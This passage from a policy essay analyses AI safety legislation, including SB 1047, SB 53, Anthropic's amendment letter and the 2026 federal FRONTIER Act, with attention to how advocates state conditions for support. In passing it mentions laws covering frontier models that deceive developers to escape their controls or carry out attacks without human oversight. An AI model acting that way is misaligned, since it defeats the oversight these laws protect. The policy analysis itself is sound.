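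Sanders answers that rivals have made such agreements before. In an AP interview that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he said that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and "we can do that again now". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Leicht accepts that some of the technical ideas for a treaty are sound, but he has seen no serious plan for getting governments to sign one.

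LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* offers at least part of a plan. China would agree to ban recursive self-improvement, and the United States would give it a reason to sign by granting it access to the world's supply of chips on equal terms. But LawAI concedes that Chinese systems could quickly catch up with or even overtake American ones, and that many people in the United States would resist the deal. The deal also covers only two countries, while Leicht worries about all of them.

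Pause advocates could answer Leicht best by changing their draft bill so that the American halt begins only when China has accepted an equivalent one and inspectors can verify it. Congress would then have no early win to take, since passing the bill would stop nothing until a deal existed. Some company leaders would also find it awkward to object, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did. But China, or an American president who disliked the halt, could postpone it indefinitely. Someone who expects a catastrophe within three years may see little difference between that and no halt.

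Such a person might prefer to stop alone and accept the risk. Suppose foreign developers are nine months behind and keep up their pace. A two-year American pause would then delay superintelligence by about nine months, and foreign developers would lead for the rest of the pause. The delay would be longer if those developers depend on American chips or learn from American models. Whether the extra time is worth losing the lead depends on how governments use that time and how careful the new leaders are, and advocates disagree about both.

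Leicht's own plan starts with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then builds up independent assessment of the companies, and only later adds narrow rules for the problems assessors find. Congress could weaken this plan too. But if it dropped the whistleblower clause, the reports would still arrive, whereas a pause that lost its treaty might leave less careful developers in the lead. Before publishing a draft, advocates can ask what each rule would do if Congress removed the clause next to it.

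If a rule would do harm without a particular provision, no wording can fully protect that provision, because Congress can delete a protective clause along with it. The advocate can only refuse to support the bill without the provision, and the refusal carries more weight if the sponsors heard about it before they started cutting.

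## Opposing with stated conditions: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In July 2024 Anthropic told California legislators which changes would win its support for SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The bill's author made many of those changes, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the governor signed a milder bill, SB 53. The letters, the amendments and both texts are public, so anyone can compare what a critic asked for with what became law. Anthropic isn't a typical safety advocate, because it was one of the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated. The safety groups that had sponsored the bill defended it.

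### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they helped develop it and campaign for it. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risk; the youth group Encode Justice; and Economic Security Action California.

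The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and some large modifications of those models. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer also had to assess the model before release, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

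Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and cloud companies would have to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

### Anthropic's letter

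In a "support if amended" letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the stricter July version of the bill. The company wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", the idea that developers should have safety plans, be honest about them, and have an incentive to make them work.

Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was that it allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the July text, a developer's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance that developers had to consider. If a developer fell short, the state could seek large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic thought the science was too new for this, and that officials might enforce the wrong precautions. Its own safety policy was less than a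 year old, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed to let companies write their own protocols and hold them responsible if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Suppose a developer spends two weeks testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, and state officials think a careful company would have spent two months. The state could have sued at once under the July text. Anthropic's version would have prevented that suit as long as the developer had published its protocol, followed it and told the truth about it, though the state could still have acted against an imminent catastrophe. But if terrorists later used the model in an attack, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

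Liability is an inadequate deterrent because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an attack would do $500 billion of damage and the developer is worth $50 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the attack by one in a thousand is worth $500 million to the public but only $50 million to the company. If the precaution costs $200 million, a company that cares only about money will skip it. After the worst catastrophes, there might also be nobody left to sue. So an advocate who mainly fears extinction has good reason to want enforcement before harm occurs, even by officials who sometimes get the details wrong.

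The letter was easy for legislative staff to use because Anthropic named the sections it wanted deleted, including those that would have created the new agency, required checks on cloud customers, and made AI and cloud companies charge uniform prices. Anthropic also asked for narrower whistleblower protection, no mention of perjury, and 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

Anthropic was vaguer about what Wiener would get in return. It promised to support the bill if he made all of its changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if he made only some. Wiener therefore couldn't know whether a partial compromise would win Anthropic's support. Anthropic could have ranked its requests, or promised to stay neutral in return for the enforcement changes alone.

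### What Wiener accepted and refused

The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Calvin listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Many matched Anthropic's requests. Developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, and courts would consider the quality of a developer's protocol when applying it. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the uniform pricing rule.

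Wiener acknowledged that the amendments "do not reflect 100%" of what Anthropic wanted, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. He kept the checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and most of the whistleblower protection. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before anyone was harmed. For the two-week test, the state could have sought such an order but not a penalty.

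The bill became stricter on audits, because the agency that took over the Frontier Model Division's work would write binding rules for auditors, while the division could only have issued guidance.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposed version. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. It did not ask him to sign, which was consistent with its July letter, since Wiener had not made all the changes.

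Anthropic partly blamed the bill's proponents for the opposition to it, saying they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens. But Anthropic's own list of changes also came late. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) dates its hearing on the bill to 2 April, more than three months before the letter.

The amendments moved Anthropic from withholding support to cautious approval, and both chambers passed the bill within two weeks, though nobody can say whether they would have passed the July version. But OpenAI wrote to oppose the amended bill on 21 August, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto the next day. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that eight members of Congress also urged a veto. Someone who preferred the July text could complain that Wiener had weakened his bill and won over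 hardly anyone.

The complaint is fairer as a criticism of how Wiener bargained. He made large concessions without a public promise from any major opponent to stop fighting the bill. When the next round of negotiations began, everyone knew he would accept the weaker text.

### Opponents who named no terms

Most opponents gave Wiener less specific guidance on how to amend the bill. OpenAI (2024) said that it favoured federal regulation. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), his office answered that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". If OpenAI's real objection was to any state regulation, Wiener could have met it only by withdrawing the bill. OpenAI released a detailed alternative, a federal framework, in June 2026, long after the California debate had ended.

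The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) opposed the bill "as drafted", which suggests that it might have accepted a different draft. But it also said the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work, and amending the bill could do little about its timing. According to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*, Meta and Google wanted rules for people who use AI to do harm, not for developers. They were proposing an alternative, but adopting it would have meant writing a different bill.

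Dean Ball and his two co-authors stated what they wanted more precisely, by drafting a federal law to forbid such state bills. For Wiener this was still plain opposition, since he couldn't amend a state bill to satisfy people who wanted states to stay out of the subject.

### Whether critics owe an alternative

Supporters of a bill often complain that its critics keep changing their objections. The letters from members of Congress seem to be an example. On 15 August, the members wrote to Newsom about their serious concerns. Four days later, they acknowledged in a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the amendments had improved the bill, but they still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

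This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the members may have disliked the basic design all along. In that case, their position never changed, and amending individual clauses would never have satisfied them. Many critics with different complaints can also be mistaken for one critic who keeps changing his mind. For example, a sponsor might fix the pricing rule for start-ups and the rules on modified models for open-source developers, and then hear from another company that dislikes audits.

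A bill's sponsor can show that a critic has changed its demands only if the critic said earlier what would satisfy it. Anthropic had listed its conditions in July, and most of its complaints in August were already on that list. Its concern about binding rules for auditors was new, but those rules had been added since July. Sponsors can't make this comparison for critics who never state their terms, which helps critics who intend to oppose every version.

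Critics can reply that nobody has to propose an alternative in order to oppose a bad bill. An engineer can warn that a bridge will collapse even if she hasn't designed a better one. A small open-source developer may know exactly how a clause would hurt it but have no lawyer to draft a replacement. If legislators listened only to people who proposed alternatives, they would hear mostly from large companies. Keeping existing law is also an alternative. Even without SB 1047, people harmed by an AI system could sue under ordinary negligence law.

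This reply is right that an objection can be sound even if the critic offers nothing better. But what else critics should have to explain depends on what they claim. Someone who says SB 1047 would be worse than no law has to defend only that comparison. CalChamber (2024), California's main business lobby, made a different claim when it welcomed the veto. It called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said SB 1047 had "missed the mark". That implies some other bill would be acceptable, so Wiener was entitled to ask which one. Salib challenged critics of New York's bill to describe the better law they were waiting for, and that challenge applies most strongly to people who make this second kind of claim.

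Saying little about what terms they would accept worked well in 2024 for opponents who wanted no law, and SB 1047 was vetoed. Safety groups can use the same tactic to defend existing state laws, but not to pass new ones.

### The veto and the expert report

Newsom could veto SB 1047, but he didn't publish any conditions for signing it while it was before the legislature. In mid-August his spokesperson said he would judge the bill on its merits if it reached his desk (Los Angeles Times, 2024). After the veto, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's objections while there was still time to change the bill.

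In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI was heading. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that the state must adopt safety protocols, with severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

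A drafter who treated the governor's veto message as a list of conditions might have written a bill that covered small developers, added duties for high-risk uses and raised the penalties. That bill would probably have drawn more opposition than SB 1047 did. Wiener complained that the governor was criticising SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough.

The day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Anthropic later described the group's approach as "trust but verify", which in practice meant requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk. The group's report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, gave Wiener a better guide than the veto message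 had. When the legislature passed SB 53, it credited the group with "sound principles" and named transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as useful tools, and these three make up most of the law. Newsom would also have found it awkward to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it became law on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin described SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The table compares SB 1047 with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

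| SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 | Nearest stated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | Kept, as a framework that large developers must publish and follow | Anthropic wanted to keep it |
| Ban on false statements about the protocol | Kept, and extended to statements about catastrophic risk | Anthropic wanted to keep it |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept, with 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anthropic asked for 15 days |
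| Whistleblower protection | Kept, mainly for employees who work on these risks | Anthropic asked for narrower protection |
| Coverage based on computing power and training cost | Computing power kept, with a revenue test of $500 million for the main duties | Anthropic accepted size thresholds, Newsom objected to them |
| CalCompute | Kept, if the state funds it | Not on Anthropic's list |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Dropped | Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm |
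| Checks on cloud customers | Dropped | Anthropic asked for this |
| Board of Frontier Models | Dropped, with existing agencies receiving the reports | Anthropic opposed creating new agencies |
| Annual outside audit | Dropped | Anthropic had concerns but did not ask for removal |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Not on Anthropic's list |
| Protocol quality considered in court after a catastrophe | Dropped | Anthropic had asked for the opposite |

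SB 53 does little to address Newsom's main written objection to SB 1047. It still selects models by size, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most of the duties. Legislators noted only that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Newsom signed it anyway, so either the expert report had changed his mind or his veto message had been a poor guide to what he would accept.

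SB 53 looks much more like the bill Anthropic described in July 2024, and it follows Anthropic's conditions most closely where they reduced the burden on developers. But it omits the clause on liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, although ordinary negligence law still applies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it had warned in its August letter that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval.

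Under SB 53, the state can penalise a developer that tested for two weeks only if the developer's own framework promised longer testing. The state doesn't have to show any harm, so in this respect SB 53 goes further than SB 1047, which was vetoed. But SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $30 million for a later one.

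Incident reporting also became weaker, which the table doesn't show. SB 1047 required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if it clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody had been hurt. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. But SB 53 makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

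SB 53 also partly addresses the U.S. Chamber's complaint about duplication. California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

### How much the letter mattered

Anthropic's letter very probably changed SB 1047. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, and the amendments appeared about three weeks after the letter. Staff could much more easily delete a section Anthropic had named than respond to a complaint that the bill was premature.

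It's harder to say how much the letter shaped SB 53. Anthropic had asked for the 15-day deadline, but others may have too. Developers including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary safety commitments, which Senator Scott Wiener's office said the new bill would write into law. Wiener also knew that Newsom had rejected a stricter bill. He might have written much the same disclosure law without Anthropic's letter. If Anthropic's conditions had been decisive, the liability clause would probably have survived.

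Opponents who stated no conditions may also have influenced SB 53. Without their campaign, Newsom might have signed SB 1047, and Wiener would then have had no reason to write a milder bill. Their pressure could explain why SB 53 required less, and Anthropic's list helps explain which provisions were dropped, but we can't separate the two effects from one veto and one successor law. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, but legislators there could borrow from California, so those laws aren't independent tests.

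## From objections to amendments: the federal frontier AI bill of 2026

By 2026 several states had passed laws on catastrophic risk, and anyone proposing a federal bill had to decide what would happen to those laws. In a legislative framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for one light national standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the framework that day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

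The executive order of December 2025 had also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, Broadband Breakfast reported. In Congress, Rep. Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign a bill to preempt state AI laws. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Rep. Lori Trahan agreed only after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April.

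Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium but accepted audits and disclosure duties, while Trahan accepted broad preemption even though she had wanted more oversight of AI. Because Obernolte needed a Democrat, the earlier refusals had probably increased what he had to concede. But refusing didn't require anyone to design an audit system, which the two sponsors negotiated over for months.

### The exchange in the June draft

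The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a frontier model that helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

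Outside auditors would check whether a large developer followed its own safety plan and whether its precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. For example, a model that would bring $2 billion in benefits could pass despite a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $1 billion. Someone who thinks no company should run a one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster that size would call this a very weak standard.

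The draft would have moved the Center for AI Standards and Innovation out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and given it $100 million a year. The center's technical standards would be voluntary, but federal officials could write binding rules for auditors and for the minimum quality of companies' safety plans. State attorneys general could enforce the law alongside the federal government. The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) said in its questions and answers on the draft that this meant the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". States would lose the power to write certain rules but could still enforce the law if federal officials ignored violations.

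In return, the three-year bar on state law would cover any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development would include training a model and deciding, before release, whether it was safe enough. The federal audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What the states would have lost

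The draft most closely resembled California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Bullock found that their transparency provisions are substantially identical, and that the draft copied some of them from SB 53 almost word for word.

RAISE also lets New York's Department of Financial Services write some rules, which could in theory force companies to publish something more useful than a token safety plan. Bullock cited xAI as an example, since it complies with California's law by publishing a plan that describes its precautions in brief, general terms. But he doubted that a New York financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

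SB 315 also requires outside audits. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but the law doesn't give any agency explicit power to define those terms. Since AI companies would pay the auditors, Bullock expected auditors to compete by giving their clients as little trouble as possible. Federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest could prevent some of this. A safety advocate comparing the draft with Illinois law would therefore need to consider how each regulated auditors, as well as how many audits it required.

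At first people disagreed about whether the draft would displace these three laws. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not override them. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws would be "federalized". The office said the draft would also affect California's law on training data and parts of its law on watermarking AI content.

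Bullock thought courts would go further and look at what a state law did in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the court found that the sales ban did this indirectly. By the same reasoning, a state rule on deploying chatbots might be struck down if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

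On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It was less clear whether it would have displaced Idaho's child safety law for chatbots. These laws have little to do with catastrophic risk, but the draft gave their supporters good reason to oppose a frontier safety bill.

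### Rejecting, accepting or repairing it

More than 130 groups signed a letter asking Congress to reject the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO among the critics of the draft's preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy objected to the draft as a whole, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

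Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That is close to true for a group that works only on those subjects, but not for one that works on catastrophic risk, because most of the binding new duties concerned that risk. Both groups could sign the same rejection without agreeing on the draft's value.

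The case for accepting the draft rested partly on the federal government's urgent need for more capacity to regulate AI, a point Bullock credits to Anton Leicht. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, Washington will have to deal with it, and an agency can't hire experts and learn to write technical rules in a few weeks. An office that started by reading safety plans would at least have staff and legal powers when the emergency came. The draft also went beyond federalising SB 53, which Leicht had said would not be enough for safety groups.

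This argument depends on the office being active in quieter times. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A neglected office might still be useful to a later administration, since the powers would already be in law, but it wouldn't have built up much expertise.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but said Congress should not pass it as written. He was most worried about its effect on future state laws. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 were meant as first steps, and he expected states to pass stricter laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. The draft would have blocked those laws, perhaps leaving a framework designed for 2026 in place for much longer.

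By the earlier test, if passing a bill would be worse than defeating it, the bill deserves opposition even if nothing better is likely to follow. But Bullock didn't want the sponsors to give up, because he also disliked what would happen without a federal law. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thought that officials might have been right about the danger, but that they had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and given the company no due process.

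So he repeated his view that preemption should match the federal rules, and he asked for whistleblower protection to cover employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law. He also wanted the bill to specify what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate, because the draft penalised companies for failing to hire an auditor but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

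He also predicted that the first change, making it clear that preemption was narrow, would probably lead an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, and some other opponents, to support the bill or become neutral. The sponsors' actions soon partly tested this prediction.

### The FRONTIER Act

The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

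The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a narrower clause in place of the general freeze. States could no longer impose new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, but they could still pass laws to protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted.

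That is close to the narrow preemption Bullock had asked for. The June draft would have displaced a state law on child abuse material, but that law could now survive. A law like SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk could probably survive too, because it is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule.

In another respect, the new clause was worse for people who worry about catastrophic risk. The June freeze would have ended after three years, but the new clause had no end date. In 2031, a state could have required incident reports within 5 days under the June draft, unless Congress had renewed the freeze, but not under the July bill. The sponsors had given child safety groups much of what they wanted, while the three frontier safety laws stayed on the list.

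The bill sorted frontier developers into three levels. All would have to report serious incidents and publish information about each frontier model they released. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for an annual outside audit. That audit would check only whether the developer followed its plan.

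Checks on the plan's adequacy would apply only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, their auditors would send an assessment to the company and the government at the same time, every six months. The June draft applied adequacy checks to any frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue, so one with $1 billion in revenue would have faced a check under that draft but not under the July version.

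The revenue test also misses laboratories like Safe Superintelligence, which could spend billions on a frontier model without having to give the government a safety plan, as long as it sold almost nothing. The Commerce official in charge could raise the bill's thresholds but apparently not lower them. As developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computation, some could fall outside the bill.

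Some provisions were much stronger. The official would have to write minimum requirements for safety plans, and either start or finish within 180 days (the summary mentions only "180-day clocks"). The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend work on a model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only after a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

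The last rule looks like a response to the Fable episode. It would give officials a legal way to stop a dangerous model and give the company a way to contest the order. It would also leave officials less room to improvise if the order proved too slow.

Bullock's other two requests had different outcomes. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, so an adverse finding could now have serious consequences. It's less clear what would happen if the auditor found a plan inadequate but saw no imminent catastrophic risk. None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections replaces the draft's whistleblower section, so the new bill protects employees less than the draft Bullock had criticised. Splitting the draft among committees may explain the omission.

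The sponsors had therefore moved furthest on preemption, which nearly every critic had attacked. In a release on Capitol Releases, Trahan's office credited seven weeks of feedback for the narrower clause. This is some evidence that the sponsors listened, though sponsors often say they did. The release doesn't show whether Bullock's proposed wording influenced them more than the number of groups that had simply refused.

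His prediction was only partly right. Public Knowledge endorsed the new bill, and Nat Purser wrote that "substantial engagement and feedback" had produced the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI acknowledged improvements but still objected. Brad Carson pointed out that the audit market would take years to set up, while preemption would start at once and never expire. He had already objected to a federal ceiling in June, and the July bill still had one, though it covered fewer subjects.

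### The conditions in the September letter

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 19 other groups and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders with what they called "the minimum threshold" for a federal framework. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that let states go further.

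The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also signed. He could say what a lesser law should contain without giving up his institute's aim of a halt.

The letter ranks its requests more clearly than Anthropic's did in 2024. The signers thought whistleblower protection and further safety rules for children's chatbots deserved attention, but left them out of the minimum. But they never said outright that they would oppose a bill that fell short. Public Knowledge signed the letter and also endorsed the July bill, which had no floor. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since the letter concerned a Senate framework and the FRONTIER Act was a House bill, but a sponsor could reasonably wonder whether the floor was a condition of support or a strong preference.

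On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. In her release, carried by Targeted News Service, she said the full bill text would follow. Broadband Breakfast reported that she still had not published it ten days later. According to Politico's account, relayed by Lau and colleagues, the changes widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

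| Condition in the letter | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Binding safety standards set by the government | Partly met. An official sets minimum requirements for safety plans, but companies write the plans and auditors judge them by weighing benefits against risks | Unknown. Press accounts mention no change to the standard, and the full text is pending |
| Mandatory independent audits | Partly met. Larger developers must hire outside auditors, but the bill's summary mentions no independent test of each model before release | At least partly met if the July audits remain. The revision adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
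| A floor that preserves stronger state laws | Unmet. States can't add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Met in the summary. The full text is pending |

The second row depends on how one reads the letter. Its signers wrote that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently", and the July bill met that demand for the larger developers. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment, which an annual check of a company's paperwork might not provide. If the signers meant that a government-approved tester must examine each new model, they could have said so in a sentence, and Trahan's staff would have known what to add.

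The floor has a similar problem. Suppose California has a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident. A court could compare the laws as a whole, or keep California's deadline and apply the federal definition. Trahan's text will have to specify which approach applies, and advocates who want a floor could propose the wording now.

### Why Trahan changed the bill

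Only the demand in the third row clearly went from unmet to met after the letter. The July bill already had audits and minimum requirements for safety plans before anyone signed the letter. The demand for a floor also predated the letter, since Carson and Haworth had both complained about a federal ceiling in June. The signers wrote to senators, while Trahan sits in the House. The letter may have shown her that 20 groups still cared about the floor after the July concessions, but she must already have known they wanted one.

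The midterm elections probably mattered more. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Trahan released her revision 16 days later. In June, Republicans controlled the House, and she needed Obernolte to get a bill considered. From January, her own party will run the committee that handles the bill, on which she sits. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revision therefore shows what one sponsor is willing to introduce when she has less need of a Republican partner.

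In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll doesn't show how many of them cared about catastrophic risk or had a view on state law.

AI incidents over the summer strengthened the case for some kind of law. The September signers cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblower accounts. Those events can explain why Trahan would want wider incident reporting and checks on AI systems that build other systems. They explain the floor less well, because someone alarmed by the same incidents might prefer a single strong federal regulator.

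She also had more to protect in the states. After the elections Democrats held 30 governorships, and they took full control of government in six more states. New York's law was about to take effect. A bill that stopped states from adding rules would have harmed safety advocates more in November than in March, because more states were now likely to write them. Because this baseline shifted, a clause could become less acceptable over the year even if its wording stayed the same.

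These causes overlapped, and a single revision isn't enough evidence to separate their effects. Even if the safety groups' conditions could not have forced the change, they may have been useful, because once the election gave Trahan room to revise the bill, she didn't need another round of consultations to learn which change the groups wanted most.

### What the floor may cost

Large technology companies have wanted preemption mostly to get uniform rules, and a floor gives up much of that uniformity. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, according to Hendrix. Schruers's association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's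 own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is also for preempting state AI laws generally, whereas Trahan's floor would displace only the weaker laws in a few areas.

Industry and safety groups are closer to agreement on the federal duties. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. It is harder to say whether companies would accept those duties if the bill no longer exempted them from state law. Some might still support the bill to avoid something stricter, or they might prefer state laws alone to state laws plus federal audits.

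Obernolte has a similar reason to hesitate. His office presented the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and the revision undoes part of that. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it expires and Trahan will have to introduce it again.

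Democrats could then pass it in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate they would have at least 56 votes and need up to four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 more than Democrats are known to have. If the floor doubles the bill's value to an advocate but halves its chance of becoming law, the advocate is no better off. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, but groups that demand the floor should have some view of both.

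A rival proposal may keep bipartisan negotiations going. Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, the same day Trahan released her revision. Beyer also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to help write AI bills.

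An outline is easier to influence than a finished bill because its sponsors haven't yet defended specific definitions and thresholds against critics. The September letter was written for any federal framework, so its signers can send the same three conditions to Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer. They would save everyone time by also proposing wording for pre-release tests and for deciding which state laws are stronger, and by saying whether they would oppose a bill without these provisions.

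## What each approach teaches policymakers about the risk

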